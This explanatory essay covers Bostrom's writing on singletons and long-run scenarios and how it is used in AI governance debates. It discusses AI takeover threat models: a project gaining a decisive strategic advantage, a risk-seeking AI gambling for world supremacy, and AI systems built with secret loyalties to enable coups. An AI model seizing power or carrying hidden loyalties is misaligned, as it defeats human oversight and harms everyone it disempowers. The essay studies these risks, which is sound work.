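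The last test makes a plateau harder to sustain, because a regime that stopped technology by controlling everyone's mind might change human life so much that it counted as posthuman. A chosen plateau is thus unlikely partly because of how Bostrom defines his terms. Anyone worried about such a regime may need to consider both the plateau and posthuman scenarios.

Civilization might reach the posthuman level gradually or very suddenly. The idea of a sudden transition goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom points out that this feedback isn't sufficient, because people and machines will make the easiest improvements first and later ones will be harder. An explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of further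 improvements for long enough to reach the posthuman level.

Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast and makes the next improvement 1.2 times as hard. Each step then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the tenth takes about seven weeks. If each improvement is instead 1.8 times as hard as the last, each step takes 1.2 times as long, and the tenth takes just over five years.

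Bostrom thinks uploads are the easiest case to assess, because they would not need to become cleverer. Copying a skilled worker would take minutes or hours, and faster hardware would make every copy think faster. The limit would be the supply of computers. He concludes that an intelligence explosion seems realistic if uploading is feasible. He treats its date as a separate question, and observes in a footnote that the predicted date had been moving back by about a year every year. Good expected it before 2000. In 1993, Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045.

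### The long run

A steady chance of change becomes a near certainty given enough time, as with the formation of a singleton. Suppose each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 1% chance of being the last, either because civilization reaches posthumanity or because everyone dies. The chance that the pattern continues beyond 500 cycles is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Bostrom attaches a proviso. The pattern will break with probability one *unless* the chance of a breakout falls towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the chance in cycle *n* is 1/(*n*+1)², which is 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance of getting through *N* cycles without a breakout is then

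(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(*N*+1)²) = (*N*+2) / (2(*N*+1))

which falls towards one half and never gets there. So although every single cycle might be the last, there is an even chance that the cycle never ends. The speed of the fall matters. If the chance is 1/(*n*+1), that is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, it also shrinks towards zero, but the chance of getting through *N* cycles is 1/(*N*+1), and the pattern is certain to break in the end.

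The argument also depends on a long timescale. If a cycle takes 10,000 years, only ten fit into the 100,000 years that Bostrom uses for extinction. With a 1% chance of a breakout in each cycle, the pattern has about a 90% chance of lasting that long. Bostrom also expects Earth to become uninhabitable in perhaps a billion years, which limits how long the cycles could continue there. By 2013 he was explaining that a "never-ending" cycle means a very long one that ends in extinction.

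Bostrom supports his case with a diagram that shows the human condition as a thin band among all the possible levels of development. The band's thinness alone is weak evidence that civilization will leave it, because something could hold civilization there, as a narrow bowl holds a marble.

By the same reasoning, a constant yearly risk of extinction, however small, would eventually be fatal. Bostrom suggests that the risk might drop sharply once civilization has superintelligent planning and self-sustaining colonies around other stars. If the risk kept dropping fast enough, civilization would have a real chance of lasting as long as physics allows.

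Baum and colleagues also doubt, for different reasons, that anything like the present state of affairs will persist into the distant future. They cite the record of mass extinctions, the eventual warming of the Sun and the upheavals that farming and industry have already caused. They add that people living in a civilization may easily overestimate how long it will last.

### Where the two texts meet

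"The Future of Humanity" describes the idea of a singleton but never uses the word, even in its notes or references. Bostrom says a plateau has "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse because it is compatible with complete stasis. His example is a very stable political system that relies on much stronger surveillance and population control and favors the status quo.

Such a system could satisfy the proviso about shrinking chances. If each generation of rulers improved its surveillance and removed more of the remaining opposition, the chance of a revolt might fall fast enough to give the regime a real prospect of never losing power.

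It would also have to be a singleton, or something very close to one, because a permanent halt would require stopping research in every country and defeating every challenge for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom makes this connection explicit in "What Is a Singleton?", where he points out that a singleton that stopped its own growth would have no outside competitors to invade it or force it to reform. But a singleton would not necessarily halt research, and could just as well promote it.

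Bostrom's two accounts of this regime are in tension. When he discusses the hurdles, he suggests that a global surveillance system used to steer human development might itself make life posthuman. When he discusses the long run, he says surveillance keeps life on the plateau. Both can be true if the regime is strong enough to stop change but not so intrusive that it transforms the people it controls, but fewer regimes would meet both conditions than either passage implies.

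In a footnote, Bostrom counts a global tyranny as an existential disaster if nobody could ever overthrow it and it was "sufficiently horrible", even though the human species would survive. A mild regime that merely froze technology would not be horrible, but it could still meet the other half of his definition by permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential.

### The 2013 revision

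In a 2013 paper that cites both works, Bostrom replaced the posthuman condition with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He sorted existential risks by how humanity might fail to reach that state or to benefit from it.

| Class of existential risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity |
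| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because of an unrecovered collapse, a plateau or recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity but in a way that wastes most of its value, either from the start or after a good beginning that could not last |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them |

The new scheme includes collapse without recovery, which the four families left out. It also splits posthumanity into different outcomes, because reaching the highest level of technology is no longer enough to classify a future. An advanced civilization of machines without consciousness, for example, would be a flawed realization.

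Bostrom suggests that the approach to maturity might be humanity's last and best chance to form a singleton. Without one, he argues, competing factions could ruin a promising start through war, harmful evolution or a race into space. But he also warns that, without adequate safeguards, global coordination strong enough to monitor everybody would create its own existential risks, such as permanent stagnation under a totalitarian regime.

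Bostrom classes every permanent plateau as an existential catastrophe because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and a civilization that never develops it loses nearly everything it could have had. Beard and Torres (2024) describe the first phase of research on existential risk as resting on an "explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview". Someone who doesn't share that worldview might consider a peaceful civilization that stayed at a comfortable level for a million years a success. Bostrom partly allows for this view, since he says that existential catastrophes are not by definition bad.

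## How have the two texts been used in debates about governing AI?

Writers on AI have used the idea of a singleton to predict that one project or machine will end up in control, to argue for global coordination strong enough to hold back dangerous AI, and to warn about power that nobody could ever take away. Some cite "What Is a Singleton?", some cite Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), and some share the idea without relying on either. They use "The Future of Humanity" much less.

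### One project in control

Bostrom suggests in the note that a decisive lead in AI could produce a singleton, but doesn't say how big the lead would have to be. In November 2008, Robin Hanson argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The researcher Carl Shulman described a scenario in which a state that was ahead in uploading could make sure its uploads were loyal ideologues, use them to disarm the world's dictatorships, and create a global singleton. Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, objected to this way of thinking. He argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. If one side expects its rivals to seize everything, it will stop sharing, and the rivals may have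 to do the same. Hanson wanted firms to pursue profits and depend on one another, as they do with other technologies.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*, which cites Bostrom's note twice. He defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to give somebody the *option* of becoming a singleton, whether or not they take it. In his view, this depends on how steep the path of progress is:

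- If it is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead, even if everyone keeps secrets.
- If it is fairly steep, a secretive leader could come to dominate through compound growth, but sharing would prevent this.
- If it contains a cliff, one more discovery could let its finder take over the world, however much everyone had shared before.

Hanson's self-fulfilling war is possible only on the fairly steep path, where the outcome depends on behaviour. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably followed such a path, but that AI's path had a cliff.

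They also hoped for different outcomes. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent because everyone would have to devote huge resources to defence. Even if no machine could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would still want uploaded minds to set up a constitutional system under majority control.

Hanson found the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario hardest to believe. As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, far faster than rival teams could react. Hanson also warned that if new AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that announce a plan to do so could needlessly provoke a serious conflict.

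*Superintelligence*, which cites the note, gave the forecast its best-known form. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how long the "takeoff" lasts, the transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once. Bostrom thought a takeoff that slow was less likely than a faster one.

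A power that has the advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world. One reason Bostrom gives is that human organisations are averse to risk. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), a reader added that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world supremacy and destruction, but that an AI that was not averse to risk might accept it.

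In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a small project could get that far. Another reader had quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of total output. (It would produce $10 trillion a year, when the world economy produced nearly $80 trillion.) He thought a firm that dominant was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

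The book devotes much less space to multipolar outcomes. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post in the same reading group, says this probably doesn't reflect a broader consensus. In the multipolar future it summarises, if cheap machines can replace people and governments regulate little, wages fall to roughly the price of the machines and the owners of capital receive all the income. If newly created minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run short. This is close to Bostrom's 2004 evolutionary argument, applied to wages and population.

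### Does a close race rule this out?

Hanson repeated his objection when the book came out. He argued that a system that is good at many tasks needs thousands of good components, and that one project could hardly improve them all faster than the rest of the world, where developers sell their improvements and build on one another's. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he added that advances are rarely very uneven and that powerful technologies rarely stay secret within one project for long.

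The AI race has been close. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

These figures date from late 2025. They support Hanson to the extent that knowledge had spread quickly and a lead of several months had not let anyone shut out the competition. But a gap measured in months means something different if progress speeds up. Suppose the ability of AI systems doubles every *T* months and the runner-up stays *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

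2^(*L*/*T*)

If ability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up. With the same lead, it is 64 times as capable if ability doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week.

This calculation partly answers Hanson, because the leader's advantage comes only from starting earlier, not from being better at innovation. But the gap would shrink if the runner-up could buy, copy or steal the leader's results. The formula also doesn't show that such rapid doubling is possible. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise, even among people who seriously worry about superintelligence.

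Some people apply the same forecast to countries. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and says the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China. Hanson feared that this kind of talk would create the war it describes. But if the technology really would give one side a sudden, decisive advantage, keeping quiet about it would not remove the danger.

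### Global control

Bostrom returned to the case for stronger coordination in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns dangerous technology in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but nuclear weapons would have been one if anybody could have made them at home from common materials.

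Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would be willing to use a terrible weapon.

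The most general remedies Bostrom considers are extremely effective policing and effective global governance. They correspond roughly to the internal and external threats in his definition of a singleton. Policing could stop people from making bombs at home, and global governance could stop an arms race between states. A world that securely had both would be a singleton or very close to one. As an example of what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, but he does not recommend it.

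Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a more specific proposal, a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They cite a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to support the claim that AI developers are stuck in a collective action problem. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

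An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. All its proactive decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

This council would have neither of the two powers in Bostrom's definition. It could not prevent threats to its own supremacy, because the two states most able to defy it would be members, and it could not act against either without that state's consent. It would control chips, training runs and some research, but not territory or taxation, and its regular budget would come from members' contributions.

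Smaller countries might see it differently, because the United States and China, acting together, could impose sanctions on a third country and, if those failed, disrupt its AI projects by other means. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton. An alliance between the United States and China on AI would cover only that technology, however, and might not be stable.

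The consensus rule is a particular weakness because the limits would probably need tightening. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. At first, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the trend continued for four years despite the restrictions on research, the same chips could produce an equally capable system in about nine days. The head of the technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council approved. The treaty thus has a procedure for extending its own rules, which a code needs in order to work as a singleton, but the procedure depends on the United States and China continuing to agree.

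The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a looser global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Oversight can expose violations, but stopping them requires a means of enforcement, such as control over chips. The MIRI draft includes such means but still falls well short of creating a singleton.

### Concentrated power and lock-in

If a singleton could last for ever, a bad one could too. Later writers call this danger lock-in, meaning that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time or for ever.

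William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, discuss lock-in among other challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving institutions very little time to adapt. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could do those jobs and keep enforcing a regime's goals after its founders died. It might therefore solve the problem of succession, which Caplan thought had softened earlier tyrannies.

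In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group might use AI to seize power. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopted, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems. They propose remedies including auditing systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities so each can check the others. A successful coup would not create a singleton if the country still had strong rivals abroad, but it could if the country had a decisive strategic advantage over other countries.

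Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends an international project with a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The project should also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The proposal draws heavily on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. A monopoly would end the race to build AGI, but it could also be dangerous because it would give any decisive advantage to one institution. That institution's internal rules would have to provide the checks that competitors provide now.

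Scher and colleagues face a similar objection, that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They agree that this could happen, but argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That comparison applies only if the developers can make the superintelligence obey them, which Scher and colleagues doubt.

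Others would rather keep power divided among several AIs. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or many, suggests that several would probably be safer because humans would be less likely to be disempowered. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had feared that they would fight each other.

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025) that talk of a coming superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI already does and strengthens the companies and experts who offer to manage the danger. On this view, worrying about a future singleton can help concentrate power now. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast, though a forecast that benefits powerful companies can still be correct.

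### Bostrom's own proposal

Bostrom has been slow to recommend any particular institution. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) listed considerations that AI policy should give extra weight to. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes a more specific proposal, in which companies develop AGI under government rules and people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The paper cites *Superintelligence* but not "What Is a Singleton?" or "The Future of Humanity".

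Bostrom expects the shares to give foreign powers a stake in the project's success, making them a little less desperate to race against it or sabotage it. He also argues that this would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The American project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal stake in it, and world share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

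That is a better measure of ownership than of control. In Bostrom's illustrative example, the most powerful class of share carries 1,000 votes and the ordinary class carries one. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the powerful class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, and his model depends on this.

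He takes no side on whether there should be one leading company or several. In either case, the host government could block dangerous products or halt development, so no company would be a singleton at the start. But he concedes that ordinary regulation could not keep up with a fast takeoff, and that much would then depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes it will be easier by then to see what should follow.

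In a preamble to the paper, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he is not proposing it out of great conviction. The model is far from a singleton. He defends it mainly as something that could actually happen, and warns that an ideal international project might take too long to set up and offer little to those who now hold power.

### What became of "The Future of Humanity"?

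"The Future of Humanity" (2007) has had little direct use in debates about governing AI. Most of those debates are about who controls the next step in development, whereas the essay's four families of scenarios describe how far civilization eventually develops.

The main contribution of "The Future of Humanity" is the Technological Completion Conjecture, which Bostrom restated in *Superintelligence*. It holds that all important basic capabilities that technology could provide will be obtained unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Bostrom argues that AI policy matters even if this is true, because it can affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. Governments could therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, a strategy he calls differential technological development.

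The essay also helps in judging the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues propose restricting research because ordinary home computers might otherwise become dangerous. That concern fits Bostrom's view that general progress makes neglected technologies easy to develop. Bostrom doubts that humanity could choose a halt lasting tens of thousands of years, but Scher and colleagues want one that lasts perhaps decades and ends once superintelligence can be built safely. The conjecture is compatible with a pause of that length because it allows for a technology to be delayed, though not given up for good.
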